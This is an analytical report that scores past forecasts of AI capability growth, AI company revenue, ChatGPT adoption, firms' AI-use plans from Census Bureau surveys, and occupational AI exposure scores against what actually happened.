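The experts' median exactly matches the result of extending the old seven-month trend from the survey's starting figure. That could be a coincidence, and the institute did not explain in its summary how most panellists reached their answers. But an outdated growth rate and starting point would produce this miss, as they did for revenue. The starting point was bound to be old because METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and may skip some models.

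The panel's longer-range answers suggest that many members also expected progress to slow. The median expert gave 2030 as the year when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress on AI.

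AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, adding a question on the doubling time of METR's task lengths. Around March, traders on a copy of that question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 36% chance to less than 3.5 months, 17% to between 3.5 and 4, and the rest to longer times, for a median just under four. METR's figure of 3.6 months is close to that. The question has not been settled, since it depends on the survey's method of fitting the trend, and its rules allow a new set of tasks only if it is comparable in difficulty to the old one. Whether METR's new tasks meet that condition could be disputed.

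### When the outcome is itself an estimate

Within the year, the AI Futures Project changed its view of whether its forecasts were too early or too late. It had moved its forecasts later during 2025, and its grading of that year found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that AI coding had advanced faster than expected over the previous three to five months. By November, the project judged that one central quantity, the speed-up of AI research due to AI itself, was five months ahead of the scenario.

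Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put that speed-up at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If that speed-up is counted as having happened, the model's forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92. They now expect AI to become able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

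But the 1.7 is an estimate, and it is much more open to doubt than a benchmark score. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's overall progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If the true speed-up were near the bottom of that range, the August models would look much less bad.

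### Revenue in 2026, gross or net

Cotra forecast $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. The $110 billion median is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion of a year earlier, although Cotra describes it as roughly a fivefold increase, which would be about $152 billion. Revenue had grown almost fivefold in 2025, so the median implied a slowdown.

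OpenAI's revenue, at least, seems to have grown more slowly in 2026. It grew 3.6-fold in 2025, from about $5.5 billion to $20 billion, and the same growth in 2026 would have brought it to $73 billion by the end of the year. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A forecaster who had learned from 2025 to trust the latest growth rate would have overestimated revenue in 2026.

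How revenue is counted matters almost as much. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to an AI model and keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the AI company reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. Under net accounting, it reports $80 of revenue. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualized revenue. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

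Whether revenue is counted gross or net can decide whether a forecast was too high or too low. In *AI 2027* the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. If that company is OpenAI, the forecast was slightly too high against its net revenue of $50 billion and too low against its gross revenue of $70 billion. Cotra's definition, December revenue times twelve, does not specify gross or net. To reach the $110 billion median, Anthropic and xAI would together need $60 billion if OpenAI's figure is net and $40 billion if it is gross. Adding OpenAI's net figure to Anthropic's gross one would mix the two methods.

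## How the speed of AI adoption was misjudged in 2022 and 2023

Before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, OpenAI's staff expected far fewer users than it attracted, and the company expected much less revenue than it earned. Over the following year, other people made bolder forecasts about jobs and about how fast companies would change, and some now look too high or too early. The table lists the forecasts from 2022 and 2023 that come closest to having a number and a date. They come from OpenAI, The Guardian, the bank Goldman Sachs, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna, the web-traffic firm Similarweb and the research firm Gartner.

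| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI staff | At most 100,000 ChatGPT users in the first week | 1 million in five days | Too low |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI | Revenue of $200 million in 2023 | More than $700 million | Too low |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI | Revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | $3.7 billion | Too low |
| December 2022 | The Guardian | Professors, programmers and journalists could be out of a job in a few years | All three occupations still employ many people | Too early, if "could" counts as a forecast |
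| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years | Unresolved | |
| May 2023 | Krishna | AI and automation could replace about 30% of 26,000 back-office jobs at IBM in five years | Unresolved until 2028 | |
| July 2023 | Similarweb | ChatGPT's novelty was wearing off | 300 million weekly users by December 2024 | Too low |
| August 2023 | OpenAI, as reported | Revenue of more than $1 billion in the next 12 months | Roughly $2 billion | Too low |
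| October 2023 | Gartner | More than 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI by 2026 | 18% to 78% at the end of 2025, depending on the survey | Too high for firms in general, unclear for large ones |

### Guesses before ChatGPT's launch

There are two accounts of how many people OpenAI's staff expected to use ChatGPT. In The Atlantic's account, quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic.

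The typical guess in the Slack poll was 20 to 100 times too low. The highest guess was ten times too low in one account and about right in the other. The accounts may describe different polls, or the guess of a million may have been a remark that nobody entered as a bet. The Atlantic published its account almost a year after the launch and The Verge two years after, when low guesses made a good story.

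OpenAI's staff had reasons to expect little from ChatGPT. About 50 friends and relatives had tried a prototype, and only about five used it every day. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Facebook had just withdrawn its AI bot, Galactica, after it produced false research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored" of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison 2025). Management had shelved the chatbot that autumn, then changed its mind when the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company.

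OpenAI's staff also acted as if they believed the low guesses about how popular ChatGPT would be. The site crashed within hours of its launch, and Nick Turley, who runs the product, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship it just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be.

Better knowledge of the technology would not have helped OpenAI's staff much in forecasting how widely ChatGPT would be used. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, from a line of models that OpenAI had been selling to developers since 2020. The main change at launch was that anyone could use such a model free by typing into a box. The staff already knew more than almost anyone about what the model could do, but a test on 50 acquaintances is little help in predicting how fast a product will spread among strangers.

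Early counts of ChatGPT's users are uncertain, which makes forecasts of its adoption hard to score. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traces the figure for the first million users to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an incentive to promote the product. The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months comes from Similarweb. The New York Times reported more than 30 million for the same date, a figure that Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, finds much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. A forecast of 60 million would have been too high by the Times's figure and too low by Similarweb's. Korzekwa also doubts that the growth broke any record, since the mobile game Pokémon GO grew faster.

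### OpenAI's revenue projections

Two weeks after ChatGPT launched, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* that OpenAI was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million in 2023, according to New York Times figures quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI's total revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to leaked documents described by TechSpot. Both projections were too low by a factor of about 3.5 or more.

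Comparing growth rates shows where the error came from. Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue* puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million.

| | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 7 times | At least 25 times |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 times | At most 5.3 times |

OpenAI's projection for growth in 2024 was about right, and nearly all of the error came from 2023. The New York Times reported that monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023. That is an 18-fold increase, from about $17 million a month. Twelve months at $17 million come to about $200 million, which is what OpenAI had projected for 2023, so the projection would have been right if revenue had stayed flat after January.

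OpenAI's 2022 projection of $1 billion in revenue for 2024 may have left out ChatGPT, which later brought in most of the company's revenue. In late 2022 OpenAI charged developers for using its models, but ChatGPT was free. The company introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. For 2024, it expected $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology. If the 2022 projection covered only sales to businesses, it matched the later figure for those sales but missed the revenue from ChatGPT. The three people who described the projection to Reuters may not have known what it included.

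Several large venture-capital firms declined to back OpenAI in 2022, questioning whether it could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. OpenAI was then valued at $20 billion, and Quartz (2026) puts its valuation at $852 billion.

By August 2023, OpenAI's monthly revenue had passed $80 million, and the news site The Information reported that the company was on track for more than $1 billion over the next 12 months. This was close to a no-change forecast, since 12 months at $80 million comes to $960 million. Monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, so if it grew at a steady rate, the total for those 12 months was about $2 billion. The forecast of "more than $1 billion" was still correct, but it would have been correct for any total above $1 billion.

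### Forecasts about firms and jobs

Few of the bold forecasts of 2023 have both a clear meaning and a date that has passed. Gartner's comes closest. In October 2023 it forecast that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them, up from less than 5% in 2023. None of the three surveys that Allen compared for the end of 2025 reaches 80%, not even the Atlanta Fed's, which also counts robotics and other technologies besides generative AI. A survey of large companies might still show that the forecast was right, because "enterprises" usually means large organisations and Gartner's definition requires only a single application. "By 2026" could also mean the beginning of the year or the end.

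Days after ChatGPT's launch, the Guardian wrote that professors, programmers and journalists "could" all be out of a job in "a few years". Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* quotes the sentence as an example of the early excitement. In Mullins's audit of old forecasts, "a few" years meant three, so this forecast would be due in December 2025. It failed if read as a firm prediction, but Mullins's analysts discarded statements that said only "may", and "could" is no stronger.

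Krishna's forecast is easier to score because it has a number and a deadline. It implies that 7,800 jobs, 30 per cent of 26,000, would go by May 2028. In 2025 Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced a couple of hundred workers in human resources. That figure covers only one department, but most of the 7,800 cuts would have to come later. Even in 2028, outsiders may struggle to tell whether AI replaced a job or IBM cut it for another reason.

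Goldman Sachs did not specify the year its ten-year forecast period starts, so the forecast has no firm due date. In December 2022 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that 2023 would bring advances that people two years earlier would have expected in 2033. His forecast can never be scored, because that would require a record from 2020 of when people expected those same advances.

### Was ChatGPT a passing fad?

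In July 2023 Similarweb reported that traffic to ChatGPT's website had fallen by about 10% in June, its first monthly drop, and suggested that the novelty was wearing off. The start of school and university summer holidays could also explain the drop, and one month of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The Verge reports that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024.

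The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in August 2023 whether generative AI might be a "dud", arguing that revenue was tiny compared with what investors seemed to expect. A forecast that people would stop using AI would have been wrong, but his warning about profits is unresolved. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) still lists Marcus among the sceptics who think expectations have outpaced the business.

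A similar dip came later, when the share of US workers using generative AI for their job fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Each survey round covered about 3,500 workers, so chance could just about explain a drop of that size. The share then rose every quarter, to 45.2% in spring 2026. Anyone who calls AI a fad should say how far use must fall, in which survey and for how long, for the claim to be right.

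### Trying AI was quick, but changing work was slow

The forecasts that were too low were about people trying a new service or OpenAI selling it to them, while those that look too high or too early were about firms reorganising around it. A person can try ChatGPT in a minute, for free and without permission, but a firm has to choose a supplier, protect its data, train its staff and redesign jobs.

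*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the best evidence for this difference. The researchers modelled their survey questions on those the US government asked about computers in 1984, three years after IBM released its first personal computer.

| | PC in 1984 | Generative AI in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first mass-market product | 3 years | 2 years |
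| Workers using it for their job | 25% | 27% |
| Adults using it outside work | 5% | 34% |

Generative AI's lead over the PC was small at work but almost sevenfold outside work. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason, because a PC was expensive and internet users had to buy a modem and pay for a connection. Generative AI spread over equipment that people already had. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Differences in survey wording may have widened the gap a little, because the 1984 survey asked about computers "at home" and the AI survey asked about use anywhere outside the job.

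Official figures for AI adoption by firms were far lower than the share of workers who said they used it. The Census Bureau's survey found that 5.4% of firms used AI in February 2024, and a few months later 27% of workers reported using generative AI. Aaron Levie, the head of the cloud-storage company Box, compares this with the early 2010s, when employees who disliked their firm's software signed up for Box on their own and the IT department learned about it later.

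Even workers who had adopted AI used it for a small part of their work. In late 2024 it assisted in 1% to 5% of all work hours, and two thirds of those who used it for their job did not use it every workday. A 2026 study by Bick and colleagues found that in 40% of occupations at least half of workers use AI, but that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

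This explanation has some weaknesses. Most of the forecasts about jobs haven't reached their target dates, so much of the support for the slow half of the explanation comes from surveys of use, and only a little from failed forecasts. Firms also helped the PC spread at work by buying the machines. Generative AI matched the PC at work partly because employees did not wait for their firms, so the 27% includes a good deal of the same quick, unofficial trying.

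### How the starting date changes the comparison

Comparing technologies by age requires a start date for each one, and the choice of date affects the comparison. Bick and colleagues date the PC from August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI from November 2022. They note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977. If the count starts in 1977, PCs took seven years to reach a quarter of workers. Generative AI could also be dated earlier, since OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020.

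| PC starts in | Generative AI starts in | Years for the PC to reach 25% of workers | Years for AI to reach 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2022 | 3 | 2 |
| 1977 | 2020 | 7 | 4 |
| 1981 | 2020 | 3 | 4 |
| 1977 | 2022 | 7 | 2 |

AI is ahead by one to five years in three of the four cases and behind in the fourth. The 1981 and 2022 dates are easy to defend. The IBM PC, for example, was the first computer to sell more than a million units. The researchers disclose that they chose the dates partly based on ChatGPT's answers.

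Measuring adoption from the first mass-market product also hides a difficulty for forecasters, because we can identify that product only after it succeeds. In November 2022, nobody could tell whether ChatGPT would succeed like the IBM PC or fail like Galactica. This starting point leaves out the slow years before a success. A forecaster who uses these curves for a new product has to estimate the chance that it will take off at all.

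The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) raised its estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39.6% of adults in the draft to 45%. It also describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, which the draft had described as equally fast. The gap is wider when the two technologies are compared at a similar age. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI, while 25% used a PC when it was just over three years old.

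Overall use of generative AI has also grown faster than internet use did. It reached 61.8% of working-age adults in spring 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT was released, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). Internet use took about seven years from 1995 to pass 60% of Americans.

Journalists also have to choose which date to count from. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time to reach a billion users at six years. That is correct counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, but it took more than eight years from its start at Harvard in 2004.

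### One billion weekly users, seven months late

OpenAI later made the opposite mistake and was too optimistic about ChatGPT's growth. It hoped that ChatGPT would have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 The Information reported that it was only about to reach that number, a signed timing error of about +7 months. In January 2026, weeks after OpenAI missed the target, its finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that people had used ChatGPT "on a scale that no one predicted".

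The Next Web gives the weekly figures:

- 400 million in February 2025
- 800 million in October 2025
- 900 million in February 2026

Use doubled in the eight months to October. At that rate, the next 25% would have taken

8 × log₂(1.25) = 2.6 months,

which leads to the end of December, exactly the target. Adding 50 million users a month, the average over the same period, would have led to February 2026. The actual pace fell to about 25 million a month over the winter and 20 million after that. OpenAI may have arrived at its target in some other way, but anyone who extended the growth rate would have made this mistake. It is what a forecaster should expect from a curve with a ceiling, although a slowdown does not show where the ceiling is, and new competition from Google's Gemini and cheaper Chinese models may also have contributed.

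Whether this counts as a large miss depends on the target's date of announcement. A seven-month delay is far outside the archive audits' 30% window if OpenAI set the target ten months ahead, but just inside it if OpenAI set the target two years ahead.

The outcome also depends on which users are counted. ChatGPT reached a billion *monthly* users in June 2026. On 31 July, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users" across all its products, including its programming tool Codex. That count is broader than the one in the target.

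OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in revenue that same year, beating its internal target of $10 billion. Since it had fewer users than planned, it must have earned more per user than it expected. Then in 2026 it missed several monthly sales targets as its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By then, the pattern of 2022 no longer helped predict which way OpenAI's forecasts would be wrong.

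### A fair sample of forecasts

The table at the start of this section can't be used to estimate how often people misjudged AI adoption, because it includes only forecasts that someone found worth repeating. If OpenAI's staff had guessed a million users, no reporter would have written about the betting pool. Five of the nine rows are about ChatGPT's first two years, and all five forecasts missed because the product was unexpectedly successful, so they are closer to one large miss than to five.

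A fair sample would choose forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out. It could include, for example, every numerical statement about AI use, revenue or jobs that the ten largest consultancies and banks published in 2022 and 2023, and every question on AI adoption that opened on a forecasting website in those years. People who had not looked up the outcomes would write the resolution criteria and decide beforehand how to score forecasts that say something "could" happen. The sample would keep unremarkable forecasts that came true, as well as overdue ones. Scorers would also compare each forecast with two baselines, no change and the recent trend, since a forecast of $200 million in revenue looks more reasonable when the previous year's figure was $28 million.

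A small example shows the value of checking every estimate. In June 2024 the forecasting company FutureSearch published estimates of OpenAI's revenue and subscribers by product. Three months later it compared them with a leaked email from OpenAI's chief operating officer and published both the accurate and inaccurate results in *OpenAI's Financials*. It had estimated 7.7 million subscribers to the main consumer plan, and the email gave more than 10 million. FutureSearch calls that accurate, allowing for growth in between. It had estimated 2.1 million subscribers to the two business plans together, while the email gave one million on "higher-priced plans". Its estimate for the smaller business plan was about nine times too high.

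FutureSearch's estimate for consumers was close and its estimate for businesses was too high, though it made both on the same day with much the same methods. It also found that The Information had put OpenAI's revenue from developers at twice the likely figure in early 2024. These few estimates are of the present, but they fit the idea that outsiders overestimate how fast firms adopt AI, and FutureSearch did not pick them for being memorable. The Census Bureau has collected a much larger set of forecasts by asking thousands of firms since 2023 whether they expect to use AI within six months.

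## Business plans and exposure scores compared with actual AI use

The AI plans that firms report to the Census Bureau are a fairer sample of forecasts than the ones journalists repeat, because the Bureau publishes them before anyone knows which will turn out right. The same survey also measures actual use. Researchers give jobs exposure scores, which rate how much AI could help with each job's tasks. Many readers took these scores as predictions of where people would adopt AI first, and surveys of workers now make it possible to test that interpretation.

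### How the Census Bureau collects firms' plans

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million US employers, excluding farms and government bodies, for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It splits the sample into six panels and contacts one every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026), and most firms don't respond. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16% in the first months of the AI questions. The rate was about 10% in the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau weights the answers to match the mix of states, industries and firm sizes, but this doesn't correct the bias that arises if firms interested in AI are also more willing to answer.

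Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it during the next six months. They can answer yes, no or "do not know". The share expecting to use AI can serve as a forecast of the share using it six months later.

The two questions cover different lengths of time. A firm that uses AI once a quarter can truthfully say it will use AI in the next six months, but it will usually say it hasn't used AI in the last two weeks. Planned use could therefore exceed reported use even if every firm predicted its own use perfectly.

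Asking firms a yes-or-no question about their plans can understate future AI use. Suppose 10 firms out of 100 are sure they will use AI, 20 give it a 30% chance, and the rest are sure they won't. If those estimates are accurate, 16 firms will use it on average, but only 10 will say yes if each firm reports its most likely outcome.

### Plans against what firms did

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), compared firms' plans with actual use six months later, using the survey's data for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the study, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that the average forecast was within 2 percentage points of actual use, with large differences between industries.

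An error of 2 percentage points is large when few firms use AI. If firms forecast that use will rise from 5% to 7% and it stays at 5%, they predicted 40% growth and there was none. At 20% use, the same error is a tenth of the total. Under the survey's original wording, use rose by about 6 points in two years, or 1.5 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 1.5 points on average. Forecasts that typically missed by close to 2 points would have done worse. "Within 2 points" could also mean the errors were much smaller, so the figure alone doesn't show whether firms' plans predicted AI use better than assuming no change.

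Three rounds of plans can be scored against "no change" from published figures:

| Firms answered in | Use at the time | Use firms expected | Use about six months later | Error of the plans | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Late 2025 | 17.5% | about 21% | 20.9% | about 0.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Spring 2026 | 19.8% | at most about 23% | 24.6% | at least 1.6 points | 4.8 points |

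The 2024 plans come from Bonney and colleagues. Allen reports that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of 5.7% a year earlier (3.9 / 0.68). The plans for late 2025 come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and those for spring 2026 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The later usage figures are averages of several rounds that Kent Applied tabulates.

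In 2024, the error in the firms' plans was three times that of a "no change" forecast, because adoption barely moved. In the two later rounds, the plans were much more accurate than "no change", but a forecast that continued the recent trend was harder to beat. Use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.8% in mid-April 2026, and continuing that trend gives 22.8% for mid-October. The firms' plans were at most about 23%, so they were hardly better than the trend, and both forecasts were too low.

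Firms' plans once predicted AI use better than the past trend did. Goldschlag found that the share of firms planning to use AI began to rise in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Growth in use sped up about six months later. According to Allen, around 9% of firms planned to use AI in early 2025, and use had reached that level by the end of June. Extending the slow growth of 2024 would have given about 7%. Firms know about budgets and contracts that don't yet show up in usage data, so they can sometimes anticipate a change of pace.

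### Are firms getting better at this?

Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve but caution that a longer series is needed to confirm it. The evidence at both ends is thin. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected AI use to grow by more than 25% in six months, and that it grew by 14%. If they expected just over 25%, they missed by about 11 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 14. If they expected 28%, both forecasts would have missed by 14 points. But the survey's AI questions only started that September, and Bonney and colleagues' two-weekly figures rose from 3.7% to 5.4% by the end of February, a 46% increase. On those figures, adoption grew faster than firms expected from the start.

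The close match that TechInformed reports covers only one quarter of plans, those made in late 2025. The spring 2026 plans, which came due after the study appeared, were too low again. Over time, then, the plans went from too high to too low to about right and back to too low. Firms may have learned something, but this pattern would also fit firms that can't foresee changes of pace very well.

Whether a forecast was too high or too low can also depend on which target date is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months, but a fact sheet for the same study dates the 22% to autumn 2026. Use averaged 21.1% from mid-May to late July, about a point below the forecast. By early October it was 24.6%, which is 2.6 points above the forecast.

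Some of the differences between industries are probably noise. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the industry figures at 1 to 3 points. If a forecast and an outcome each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, so sampling error alone can easily make a forecast look 3 points wrong. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services underestimated their growth in AI use up to the second quarter of 2026. Finance firms had expected a rise of about 3 points from roughly 30%, and the Census Bureau measured 33.9% in the spring, about one point above their forecast. The Bureau found no statistically significant change in the industry since December.

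An accurate total also doesn't show that individual firms knew what they would do. If 21% of firms plan to use AI and 21% later do, they could all be the same firms. Alternatively, a quarter of the planners could have ended up not using it, while an equal number of other firms used it without having planned to. The Bureau sends each firm the questionnaire every 12 weeks, so linking a firm's answers from 24 weeks apart would show which happened, for firms that answer both times.

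Firms' plans also leave out AI that they don't choose to adopt, such as a feature added to their accounting software. Bonney and colleagues warn that respondents may not know about such use even after it starts. In the Bureau's test interviews, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans.

Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later data for whole industries, to check whether early adopters got what they wanted. In industries where firms more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity later grew relatively faster. In industries where they more often wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant relative fall. Few firms used AI in those years, so its effects could easily be missed in industry totals.

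### A new question almost doubled measured use

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. Measured use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag. The old series had been rising by about 4 points a year, so real growth in those two months can account for less than one of the 7 points.

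The effect varied a lot by industry. Allen's figures imply that measured use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The relative increase was probably largest in manufacturing because many manufacturers used AI in the office but not in production.

Because the question's wording changed, nobody can properly score the forecasts firms had already made. In the last surveys with the old wording, about 14% of firms planned to use AI and about 10% were using it. By March 2026, when those plans came due, about 19% reported using AI under the new wording. A direct comparison makes the forecast look 5 points too low, but the new wording produced a figure about 1.7 times the old one when it was introduced. If that ratio held, the old wording would have produced about 11% in March, making the forecast 3 points too high.

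Plans from roughly April to September 2025 all have this problem, because they came due after the Bureau had dropped the old question. The Bureau could have avoided it by continuing to ask half the firms the old question for a few months. A government shutdown also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, leaving a gap in the data.

The rewording also left unresolved a dispute about whether adoption was slowing. Willison recalls that in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. Measured use at those companies had slipped from about 14% to 12%. It had reached about 40% by October 2026, but that figure comes from the new question, so we can't tell how long the dip in the old measure would have lasted.

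Some changes of wording matter less. When the Bureau changed the name to "Super Intelligence" but still asked about any business function, the share of firms that reported using AI barely changed. It was 24.6% in the last round before the switch, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

### What exposure scores rate

An exposure score estimates how useful AI could be in a job, whether or not anyone uses it. To build one, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on each task in a job. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that qualified, in three versions that assume increasingly capable AI. Felten and colleagues (2021) instead compared the abilities a job requires with what AI systems had been shown to do. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and the text of patents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues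 (2018) rated how suitable jobs were for machine learning.

Bick and colleagues compared these scores with what American workers said about their own use of generative AI in four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Score | Share of the variation in use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 1% |
| Webb (2020) | 23% |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | 53% |
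| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), least capable AI | 5% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), middle version | 40% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), most capable AI | 50% |

The best scores therefore explain about half of the variation. Based on the distribution that Bick and colleagues publish, average use is about 44%, and predicting that average for every occupation would typically miss by about 21 points. Using the best score reduces the typical miss to about 14 points. That is a real improvement, but someone planning training for a particular occupation could still be far off.

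This test is also easier than a real forecast would be. Exposure scores don't predict a date or a percentage, so Bick and colleagues fitted a line between the scores and actual use after the fact. A forecaster in 2023 would have had to guess that line and pick a score without knowing which would do best. The version by Eloundou and colleagues that assumed the least capable AI turned out to be nearly useless.

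Exposure scores also go out of date. Bick and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2026), who applied the Eloundou method to newer models and got notably different ratings.

### Where the scores went wrong

The largest misses show which jobs the line based on the Eloundou scores put too high or too low:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
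| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Many of the jobs with less use than predicted are clerical. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers often follow fixed procedures and handle confidential data, and may have weaker incentives or fewer technical skills. Workers in the jobs with more use than predicted tend to have more freedom to decide how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

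A list of the biggest misses will also tend to include the noisiest estimates. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. For a sample that size and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a figure like the 61% for construction equipment operators could be well off if few of them were surveyed. The pattern among clerical jobs is more convincing because the misses for several similar occupations are in the same direction.

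Bick and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an accurate rating of AI's usefulness can still predict use badly. A worker adopts AI for a task if the productivity gain *g* is at least as large as that worker's cost of adopting it, χ. The share of workers who use AI for the task is then

*a* = Pr(χ ≤ *g*).

An exposure score estimates *g*, or only whether *g* passes some threshold. It leaves out χ, which covers obstacles to adoption such as learning time, company rules and legal risk. Suppose AI would raise productivity by 30% in two tasks, so both get the same exposure score. In the first task, workers' χ is spread evenly between 0% and 60% on the same scale, so half of them adopt AI. In the second, which involves patients' records, χ is spread evenly between 20% and 120%, so only a tenth do.

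Costs can also fall while the exposure score stays the same. AI use in some of the clerical jobs may catch up with their scores once employers approve a tool for confidential data, so a poor match in 2026 doesn't show that the ratings of potential were wrong.

### Workers in the same job differ more than jobs do

The scores are much weaker at predicting what a particular person will do. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether workers use generative AI, and the best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%. The type of task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and adding who the worker is raises that to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain very little of the difference between workers, so some people use AI for much of their work while others with the same job and similar backgrounds hardly use it.

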